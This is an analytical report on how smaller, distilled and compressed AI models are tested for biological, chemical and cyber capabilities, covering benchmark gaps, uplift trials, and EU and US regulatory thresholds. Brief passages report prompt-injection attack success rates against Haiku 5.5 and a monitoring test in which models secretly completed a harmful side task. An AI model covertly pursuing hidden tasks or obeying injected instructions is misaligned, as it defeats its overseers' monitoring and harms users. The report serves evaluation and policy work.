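OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b (21 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) together. It trained them similarly, so they make a better comparison than most pairs of models. The table gives their scores without tools, in percent. The last column is the larger model's odds of a correct answer divided by the smaller model's.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Ratio of odds |
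|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.7 | 92.5 | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.9 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 85.3 | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 1.6 |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 15.5 | 29.8 | 2.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 | 2.8 |

The models score almost the same in mathematics, where they can work out an answer, and differ most on isolated facts, which they have to remember. The gap on GPQA falls in between. The storage limit would explain this pattern, and OpenAI also attributes the smaller model's weaker results on knowledge questions to its size. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered 91% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer only about 2%. Someone without training in biology would struggle to tell such errors from good advice.

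The gap on a virology test could be closer to the GPQA gap or the SimpleQA gap, depending on how much the questions rely on rare facts. OpenAI's published biology results don't show which, because they cover only the 120b model. Wallace and colleagues say they focused on it because it was the more capable of the two. There also seem to be no published VCT results for Qwen3.8-27B, so nobody outside the developers can say how far the best small models trail on practical virology.

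Some small models have been tested on WMDP. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 72% and 87% across WMDP's three subjects, while Darwin1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter science model, was among the lowest scorers. The models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the main reason for the gap.

Among large models, size predicts biology scores poorly. In Reflection AI's comparison, Beam got 52% on the text-only questions of the latest VCT, ahead of the stronger general model Kimi K3 (50.5%) and behind GLM-5.2 (56.4%). Experts got 21.1%. The comparison includes gpt-oss-120b but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

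Chemistry has much less public evidence. OpenAI's card lists five tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", and all five are about biology. Reflection AI used the 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, and its 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to the four answer letters, so the models could not reason before answering. No published test seems to measure how well a small model handles practical problems in a chemistry laboratory, or how much it helps a person there.

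### Filtering the training data

Developers can also change what a model knows without changing its size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about that subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training these models further on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, the protection held up far better than methods applied after training.

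Two small models with the same general benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in hazardous knowledge. Adding large amounts of specialist biology to the training data would presumably increase that knowledge, whereas filtering reduces it.

Milder filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, which had similar general scores but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is probably because a model can still learn most of a text's content from half as many copies.

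Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning, which WMDP was partly designed to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cautions that a lower WMDP score doesn't prove the dangerous ability is gone. The model may have lost the answers to these questions but kept related knowledge.

### Looking facts up

One objection to the storage argument is that a model can look up facts instead of remembering them. *EffGen* (2026), which presents software for running small models as agents, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. The table gives their scores in percent on SimpleQA and on GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools.

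| Parameters (billions) | SimpleQA, model alone | SimpleQA, with EffGen | GAIA, model alone | GAIA, with EffGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 40 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 58 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 76 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| 14 | 8 | 72 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 32 | 14 | 84 | 15.6 | 28.1 |

With tools, the 7-billion-parameter model answered five times as many of SimpleQA's factual questions as the 32-billion-parameter model did from memory. Limiting the facts a model stores is therefore a weak protection when those facts are easy to find. The tools helped much less on GAIA, where even the largest model failed more than 70% of the questions. The samples appear, from the scores, to have been only about 50 and 32 questions, and the software's own developers ran the comparison. The choice of software also mattered a great deal, since the 7-billion-parameter model reached only 32% to 46% on SimpleQA with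 three rival programs.

Tools also narrowed the gap between OpenAI's two models, from 4.0 points to 1.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 8.6 to 6.7 on GPQA.

None of these tests covers hazardous biology. The nearest published evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input. This is an important limit on filtering, and it shows that a model with 6.9 billion parameters can make some use of material it never learned. For the much larger gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology scores to web browsing and the removal of refusals. Having the model answer a multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. Repeated attempts helped small models a lot at the command line, but they may be of little use when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

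Search has limits. A model has to look for the right information and identify which of two conflicting sources is correct, and some laboratory know-how isn't written down anywhere. Web searches also leave a record with an outside company, though a person could avoid this by downloading the documents beforehand. Even so, an evaluation of a small model should at least give it search and a collection of relevant papers, because testing it from memory alone could greatly underestimate its abilities.

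### Trials with people

The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on computer-based tasks, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts without AI.

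The written questions went to only ten people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices who used models. The novices either failed to get the best answers out of the models or didn't recognise them.

The results were very different in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to learn a series of tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. All the participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models of summer 2025, without the filters companies normally use to block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

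So few people succeeded in either group that, if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about two times out of three. People with models did get further through most of the steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

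Strong test scores may have brought so little practical benefit because text can't teach manual skills, or because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also give an example of a 2026 model correctly advising on something a mid-2025 model got wrong. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the summer 2025 results will become less reassuring as models improve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people already rely too much on inexperience as a protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

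Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory procedure involving a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. Seventeen people scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. A trial of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion, especially without a control group that used no model.

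No published uplift trial in biology or chemistry seems to have tested a model that runs on one graphics card. Zhang, Knight and colleagues used frontier models on company servers, as did Hong and colleagues. Participants in both trials could also choose o4-mini, whose size isn't public, but they could switch between models, so the results don't show what it contributed. Beam has open weights but would need about 250 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

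The laboratory trial may still be a rough guide to today's small models. If these are about a year behind the frontier, as they were on Epoch AI's general index in spring 2026, their general ability is similar to or slightly above that of the models Hong and colleagues tested. They probably store fewer rare facts than those much larger models, and in the trial the models' mistakes often concerned specific materials and DNA sequences. On this reasoning, a small model would give a complete beginner modest help at most. Like the estimate for cyber attacks, this is a guess based on a general score. It is a poor guide to how much a small model would help trained biologists, who can ask more precise questions and discard bad answers.

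## How developers and laws treat smaller versions

Developers often release a large model for hard tasks alongside smaller, cheaper versions for routine ones. They usually test the large model most thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and argue that the smaller ones need less testing because they are weaker. OpenAI, for example, published biology results only for the larger of its two gpt-oss models. The argument fails if the smaller model is better at something dangerous despite being weaker overall, or if the developer releases it with fewer protections.

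Anthropic publishes its reasons in some detail. Its Haiku models are its smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus. It doesn't disclose their parameter counts and offers them only through hosted services, so even a Haiku model may be too large to run on a home computer.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic assigned each new model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections against misuse and theft. ASL-3 was for models that might significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or similar weapons, and ASL-2 was the level below. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the two models released before Haiku 4.5, both had ASL-3 protections.

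Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes a shorter assessment intended to rule out the need for ASL-3. The company ran only automated tests, with no trials involving human participants and no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It also skipped the government testing that earlier models had gone through, because it didn't consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

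Anthropic compared the results with those of Sonnet 4, a larger model it had released with ASL-2 protections in May 2025. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Releases Claude Haiku 4.5, Making Near‑Frontier Performance the Free Default*, the company reported similar coding performance for the two models, with Haiku 4.5 scoring 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The results of the dangerous-capability tests were less uniform.

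| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks, average solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 32% | 36% |
| First long virology task | 76% | 60% |
| Second long virology task | 17% | 58% |
| Cyber challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 at software engineering and solved seven fewer cyber challenges. It did much better than Sonnet 4 on one of the two long virology tasks, mainly because of the part about designing genetic sequences. Anthropic noted that Haiku did badly on the same part of the other task and concluded that it wasn't reliably good at this kind of work. That conclusion is reasonable, though two tasks are limited evidence.

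Anthropic also tried to avoid underrating the model by testing several versions, including some without refusal training, and publishing the scores of the most capable one. Skipping the human trials probably mattered little in this case. In the laboratory trial described earlier, models helped beginners less than their test scores suggested. Low scores on automated tests are therefore fairly good evidence that a model wouldn't help beginners much, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't help experts.

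### Claude Haiku 5.5

When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, it did not rule out that people with only basic technical training could get substantial help from the model in making chemical or biological weapons of kinds that already exist. In the summaries on its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as meeting the threshold for this danger, called CB-1. ASL-3 was meant to address much the same danger. Anthropic therefore went from treating Haiku as below the threshold to treating it as above the threshold in one year, and a policy that exempted Haiku models because of their size would have been out of date by then.

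Anthropic again used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons risks, because Haiku 5.5 "is not at the frontier". On four tests related to the CB-1 threshold, the model scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. A second threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in this area. None of those models met CB-2, so the company concluded that Haiku 5.5 didn't either.

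This kind of inference works only while the larger model is below the threshold. Once Opus has crossed a threshold, Haiku could be on either side of it, even though Haiku is weaker. The developer then has to test Haiku or assume that it has crossed too. For CB-1, Anthropic ran some tests and gave Haiku 5.5 the matching protections.

The table compares Haiku 5.5 with two larger Anthropic models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the cyber results. Anthropic measured them with its cyber safeguards switched off and tested a pre-release version of Haiku.

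| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage cyber challenges completed | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% |
| Harmful coding requests refused | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Chemical and biological threshold met | CB-1 | CB-1 | CB-1 |
| Biological safeguards | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 | Broader |

General scores would have been a poor guide to the first row. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, wrote that the model approaches Sonnet 5.5 on benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports ratings of 1620 for Haiku 5.5 and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5 on GDPval-AA, which rates models on office work. Haiku 4.5 was rated 735 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 1437. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Luna costs the same as Haiku 5.5 for shorter requests. If these ratings follow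 the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Sonnet's work to Haiku's about 78% of the time. That is a clear lead, but Sonnet completed 14 times as many of the cyber challenges. Haiku 5.5 also took control of V8, the Chrome engine that runs websites' code, in only 4 of 410 attempts. GLM-5.3 had succeeded 50 times in what seems to be the same test.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are even closer in general ability. They score 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's index, which combines many tests. Yet Sonnet completed a third fewer cyber challenges than Opus, and Anthropic judged it much less able to help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore gave Sonnet the narrower biological safeguards, which restrict researchers less.

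In these comparisons the smaller model is less dangerous than its general scores suggest, with some exceptions. Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions. It was also easier than Opus 5.5 to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5. The refusal rates in the table do not show this weakness.

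A less capable model can still act in ways its developer didn't intend, so Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 for misaligned behaviour instead of relying on the larger models to settle the question. It tested whether Haiku could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. On one test, when a monitoring program couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku often declined to try.

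### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lets them do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. For example, a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that if Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for those two.

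The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. Everyone who signs has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. A new model could qualify for lighter treatment on manipulation and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

First, the developer needs a reference model. It must have passed the full assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out can also serve, even without this assessment. Either way, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and protections, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under the chapter, developers are assumed to know enough about their own models, but about anyone else's only if they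 have everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company that distils a rival's closed model will therefore find it very hard to use that model as its reference.

The new model then has to meet these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. This applies to every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
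3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or protections that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

When judging the scores and the known differences, the developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. Suppose the new model scores 59% on a cyber test with 200 questions and the reference model scores 60%. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, so the new model may well be more capable. A wide enough margin would require a clearer difference or a longer test.

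If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the report's six-monthly update. The developer still has to write the report, explain in it how the model meets each condition, and report serious incidents. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

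The developer itself decides whether all these conditions are met. The AI Office receives the developer's explanation, but no outside evaluator has to check the claim that outside evaluation is unnecessary.

#### Applying the rule to Haiku 4.5

Anthropic made its decision on Haiku 4.5 under its own policy, but the published scores show how much the result under the EU rule would depend on the choice of reference model. Sonnet 4 could be a reference because it is Anthropic's own model and was on the market before July 2025. However, Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on one virology task, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4, so it would fail the second condition unless Anthropic could show that the gain didn't materially increase the risk. Anthropic's main argument would be Haiku 4.5's poor result on the other virology task.

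Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Haiku 4.5 on that virology task, but it also had ASL-3 protections, while Haiku 4.5 had only ASL-2. If Anthropic had used Sonnet as the reference, it would have had to argue that Haiku's lower ability made up for its weaker protections.

### A distilled model with open weights

Suppose a company's closed model has passed the full assessment. The company trains a smaller student model on that model's outputs, and the student scores two points lower on general tests and one point lower on tests of hacking and biology, a difference large enough to be reliable. The company then publishes the student's parameters. Does the student count as similarly safe?

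The benchmark condition doesn't account for the difference, because the student's scores are all lower whether anyone can download it or the company keeps it on its own servers. The safety margin doesn't help much either, because it covers uncertainty about the comparison, not the known fact that anyone can download the student.

The condition on different routes to harm should catch a student model whose parameters are public, because an attacker can train away its refusals and no longer has to get past the company's filters. The chapter lists the release strategy and the ease of removing a model's safeguards among the sources of risk that developers should consider. But a company that described the danger only as "someone uses the model for a cyberattack" might still claim that nothing had changed, so the condition's effect depends on how detailed the company's scenarios are.

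The condition on known differences is harder to avoid. It explicitly mentions protections, and the chapter's examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users and withholding the parameters at first. Publishing the student removes all of these for anyone who downloads it. To qualify, the company would have to show that removing them doesn't materially increase the risk. It might be able to if equally capable open models were already available, or if the reference model had passed its own assessment as an open-weight model.

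Other differences could fall outside the rule because nobody looked for them. The required benchmarks measure abilities, while refusals come under the condition on known differences. Some of the compressed models in Kadadekar's tests refused far less often than their originals, and a company that hadn't measured refusals wouldn't know about the difference. The rest of the code still requires some evaluation of the new model's behaviour, but the chapter doesn't specify how far the company can reduce it. Adding a refusal test to the benchmark condition would close this gap with little extra work.

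If a new model was trained on the test questions, this contamination makes it look more capable than it is and may lead to an unnecessary assessment. A less obvious error occurs when only the reference model was trained on them, because its inflated score makes the new model look safely weaker.

The six-month period also works poorly for open-weight models. If a company discovers that its reference model was more dangerous than it thought, it can restrict access to a closed student model while it completes the missing tests, but it can't do this once it has released the student's weights.

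### The case for lighter testing

The drafters' main argument is proportionality. The chapter says that scrutiny should match the risk and that developers needn't repeat assessments that still apply. Full assessments take a long time and need specialists in both AI and the dangerous field. The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of a single risk. If a company with one large model and five smaller versions had to fully assess all six, it would probably have less time for the large one, where new dangers are most likely to appear first.

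The independent experts who chaired the drafting also wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They believed the law concerns risks specific to the most advanced models. They wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people, which suggests that regulators' time is also limited.

Anthropic's results support this argument for closed models in the same family. More outside testing of Haiku 5.5's hacking ability would have been a poor use of resources, given that Opus 5.5 completed 20 times as many of the challenges. The argument weakens as the smaller model's abilities approach the larger one's, and weakens further if the developer removes protections. Distillation into an open-weight model can both narrow the gap and remove protections.

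Under this chapter of the code, developers don't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption doesn't depend on a reference model. It makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means that each stronger open-weight release can end the duty to guard weaker closed models. If the developer compares only general ability, these can include closed models that are better than the open one at a particular dangerous skill.

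### Thresholds based on training compute

Before any of these conditions matter, a model has to fall within the law. Under the AI Act, a model presumptively carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, that is, additions and multiplications. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, without arguing about which tests are fair. A common approximation is:

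training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The table applies the formula to an invented teacher and two ways of making a student.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 |
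| Student trained from scratch | 27 billion | 40 trillion | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Extra training of an existing 27-billion-parameter model on the teacher's solutions | 27 billion | 10 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 |

The teacher is far above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and the student trained from scratch is below it. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The method in the last row resembles the one DeepSeek used to make its R1 students. This method can greatly improve a model's reasoning, but it adds only 0.025% to the 6.5 × 10^24 operations used in the original training.

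Counting the operations the teacher used to write the solutions would hardly change this. Producing 10 billion tokens takes about 10^22 operations, a tiny fraction of those used to train the student. The student would cross the threshold only if the law also counted the operations used to train the teacher. That rule would reflect where much of the student's ability came from, but it would also cover a very weak student trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

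A model compressed by pruning or quantization keeps parameters from the original training, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as a version of the original model and count all the operations that went into it, including the original training.

The chairs of the EU drafting group warned of the opposite problem, that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to update it and to consider measures of capability. Raising the threshold would exempt older and more ordinary large models, but it would also exempt even more distilled models, so only a measure of capability could fix both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone must first notice that the model is dangerous.

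### New York and California

New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model at a computing cost of over $5 million. Its duties applied to large developers, which had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

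If a graphics card costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Training the hypothetical student model from scratch would cost about $9 million, so it would fall under the act. The extra training in the last row of the table would cost a little over $2,000, or about $16,000 with the teacher's work included. The $5 million clause would therefore have covered expensive distilled models but not the cheap method that many developers use. A start-up that distilled someone else's frontier model would also have been exempt, because it wouldn't have been a large developer.

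California took a simpler approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Because the count includes the original training, a pruned or fine-tuned version of a frontier model would probably still be covered. The law doesn't mention distillation, but a student model with its own, separately trained parameters would not be covered, however closely it matched its teacher.

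SB 53 mainly requires developers of frontier models to be transparent. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law does not require any particular dangerous-capability test for a smaller version.

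Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test and adopted much of SB 53's wording. It also appears to have dropped the separate category for distilled models along with the old definitions. The next table shows how each law would treat the student trained from scratch.

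| Law | Threshold | Student trained with 6.5 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Covered only if designated |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| New York, 2025 text | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Covered if made by a large developer |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 operations | Apparently not covered |

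A company's duties for its large models may still lead it to test the small ones, because SB 53 requires a company that publishes a plan to assess all its new models to follow it. A company that makes only small models has no such plan to follow, even if one of them is the most capable model that people can run at home. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, so legislators can regularly reconsider whether the number of operations alone is the right test.

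## How to test a compressed model for dangerous capabilities

If a developer has already assessed a large model for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator judging a compressed version can rely on that assessment, compare the two models on quick tests (which the EU code accepts under certain conditions), or test the compressed version in full.

Relying on the original model's assessment requires no new testing and is sometimes good enough. Rounding or removing parameters gives a model no new information, so if the original failed dangerous tasks by a wide margin even with its refusals removed, a quantized or pruned copy will very probably fail them too. This reasoning is weaker for a distilled model, which may also have learned from other material. It doesn't apply when the original can do dangerous tasks, as with Anthropic's larger models and Haiku 5.5.

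### Quick comparisons and fuller tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, compare a new model with one they have already assessed. This relative capability assessment relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days. The new model passes if it is less capable than a model that was safe without any safeguards. It also passes if it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, provided it will have similar ones. A downloadable copy of a hosted model can't pass the second way if the original's safety depended on filters on the company's servers.

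Such comparisons are cheap and easy to repeat, but benchmarks relate only indirectly to real harm and can miss a gain in one dangerous skill. The Forum also warns that small gains matter more when a model is already close to a danger threshold. Refusals can also distort the results. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish testing Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

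A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts consider necessary for a particular harm, such as the laboratory know-how that a novice lacks. A clear failure is evidence that the model poses little danger of that kind, whereas a comparison with other models only ranks them. These assessments take between a few days and a couple of weeks. They can mislead if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models, one that generates good ideas and another that is better at the details. Small models are especially easy to combine because a person can keep several on one computer.

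The Forum also describes threat simulations, in which people or models work through a harmless version of a large part of an attack. These are the most realistic tests but cost too much to run for every model.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends starting with tests that need few resources and could show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, it recommends moving on to more resource-intensive tests. The draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes a 7-billion-parameter model, but the same order of tests would work at any size.

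Neither document gives a rule for compressed models. Under a reasonable rule, a quantized copy of a model far below the danger threshold would need only a quick comparison with the original and a refusal test. Distilled models, and any copy of a model near or above the threshold, would need their own bottleneck tests.

### A testing procedure

Most of the steps below have some support in official guidance, all of it voluntary. Besides NIST's draft, the main official source is *Best Practice* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. *Best Practice* covers automated tests of ability and leaves tests of refusal and of agents to other documents. The Forum's advice reflects industry practice, and AISI's comes from its research.

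1. Test the file that people will download, in the software they are likely to use. NAAIMES warns that two hosting companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has quantized it. To catch such differences and faulty software, evaluators should first check a few results against published scores. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends testing the released model or one very similar to it.

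2. Use private or newly written questions. NIST and NAAIMES both recommend this to avoid contamination, and it matters for distilled models because their teacher may have seen the public questions. NAAIMES also recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of them, and reporting results only on the rest. Evaluators should grade both models by the same rules but may need different prompts to get the best out of each.

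3. Test each danger separately. NIST points out that skill at finding memory errors in programs is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems, and both are cyber skills. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model. It also makes sense to test refusal separately for each compression method, an inference from Kadadekar's very uneven results.

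4. Include long tasks, and run them with several limits on the number of tokens. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones. If small models gain as little as older ones, which nobody seems to have tested, a low limit would make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

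5. Allow the tools, further training and repeated attempts that a likely misuser could afford. NIST and the Forum both recommend this. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, NIST advises taking that into account when interpreting the results. Further training is cheaper for a small model, so leaving it out is harder to justify.

6. Report results at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend comparing models over a wide range of computing budgets. Results at low budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and results at high budgets about well-funded groups. NIST suggests equalising computing costs in cyber tests where appropriate. Equal numbers of tokens aren't enough for this, because a small model's tokens are usually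 much cheaper.

7. State the uncertainty. NAAIMES asks for standard errors or similar measures. They matter most when a model appears to fail completely. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would fail 20 tries in a row 36% of the time, yet an attacker who could make 50 tries would succeed at least once 92% of the time. For chemical and biological risks, NIST recommends caution when different tests give conflicting results.

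### An invented example: equal attempts and equal money

Imagine a small model that solves 10% of a set of tasks per try and a large model that solves 50%. A try costs $5 with the large model and a fiftieth of that, $0.10, with the small one. Assume for now that all the tasks are equally hard for each model, that tries are independent, and that a perfect checker recognises every success. A model with a chance p of success per try then solves this share of the tasks within n tries:

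1 − (1 − p)^n

With five tries each, the small model solves 41% of the tasks and the large one 97%. But $5 buys 50 tries with the small model, enough to solve 99.5% of the tasks, and only one try with the large model, which solves 50%. The small model passes 50% after seven tries, which cost $0.70.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends a measure called cost per success, which the security company Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Here it is $1 for the small model and $10 for the large one.

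The small model's advantage depends on it having some chance of solving every task. Suppose instead that it solves a fifth of the tasks half of the time and never solves the others. It still solves 10% of the tasks per try on average, but it can't solve more than 20% of them, however many tries it gets. The table shows both versions of the small model.

| Tries allowed | Large model | Small model, 10% chance on every task | Small model, no chance on 80% of tasks |
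|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Five each | 97% | 41% | 19% |
| $5 each (1 large, 50 small) | 50% | 99.5% | 20% |
| $25 each (5 large, 250 small) | 97% | almost 100% | 20% |

The two versions of the small model have the same single-try score, but on an equal budget one easily beats the large model and the other loses badly. Evaluators can tell them apart only by running many tries on each task and counting the tasks that the model never solves. Qwen3.5-9B's command-line results fell between these extremes. Adding a second small model helps only if it can solve tasks the first cannot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lists shared blind spots among the reasons such calculations go wrong.

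The assumption of a perfect checker matters just as much. In the version where the small model has a 10% chance on every task, if the checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones, it accepts 10 right answers and 18 wrong ones out of 100. Someone who uses the first accepted answer will be right only 36% of the time, however many tries the small model gets, while one unchecked try with the large model is right 50% of the time.

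*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) states that no budget lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the weak model's answers, even after passing the check, are right less often than the strong model's first answer. In this example, that happens when the checker accepts more than one in nine wrong answers. The paper also found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed ordinary tests but failed more thorough ones, so assuming the same checker error for both models may overstate the small model's performance.

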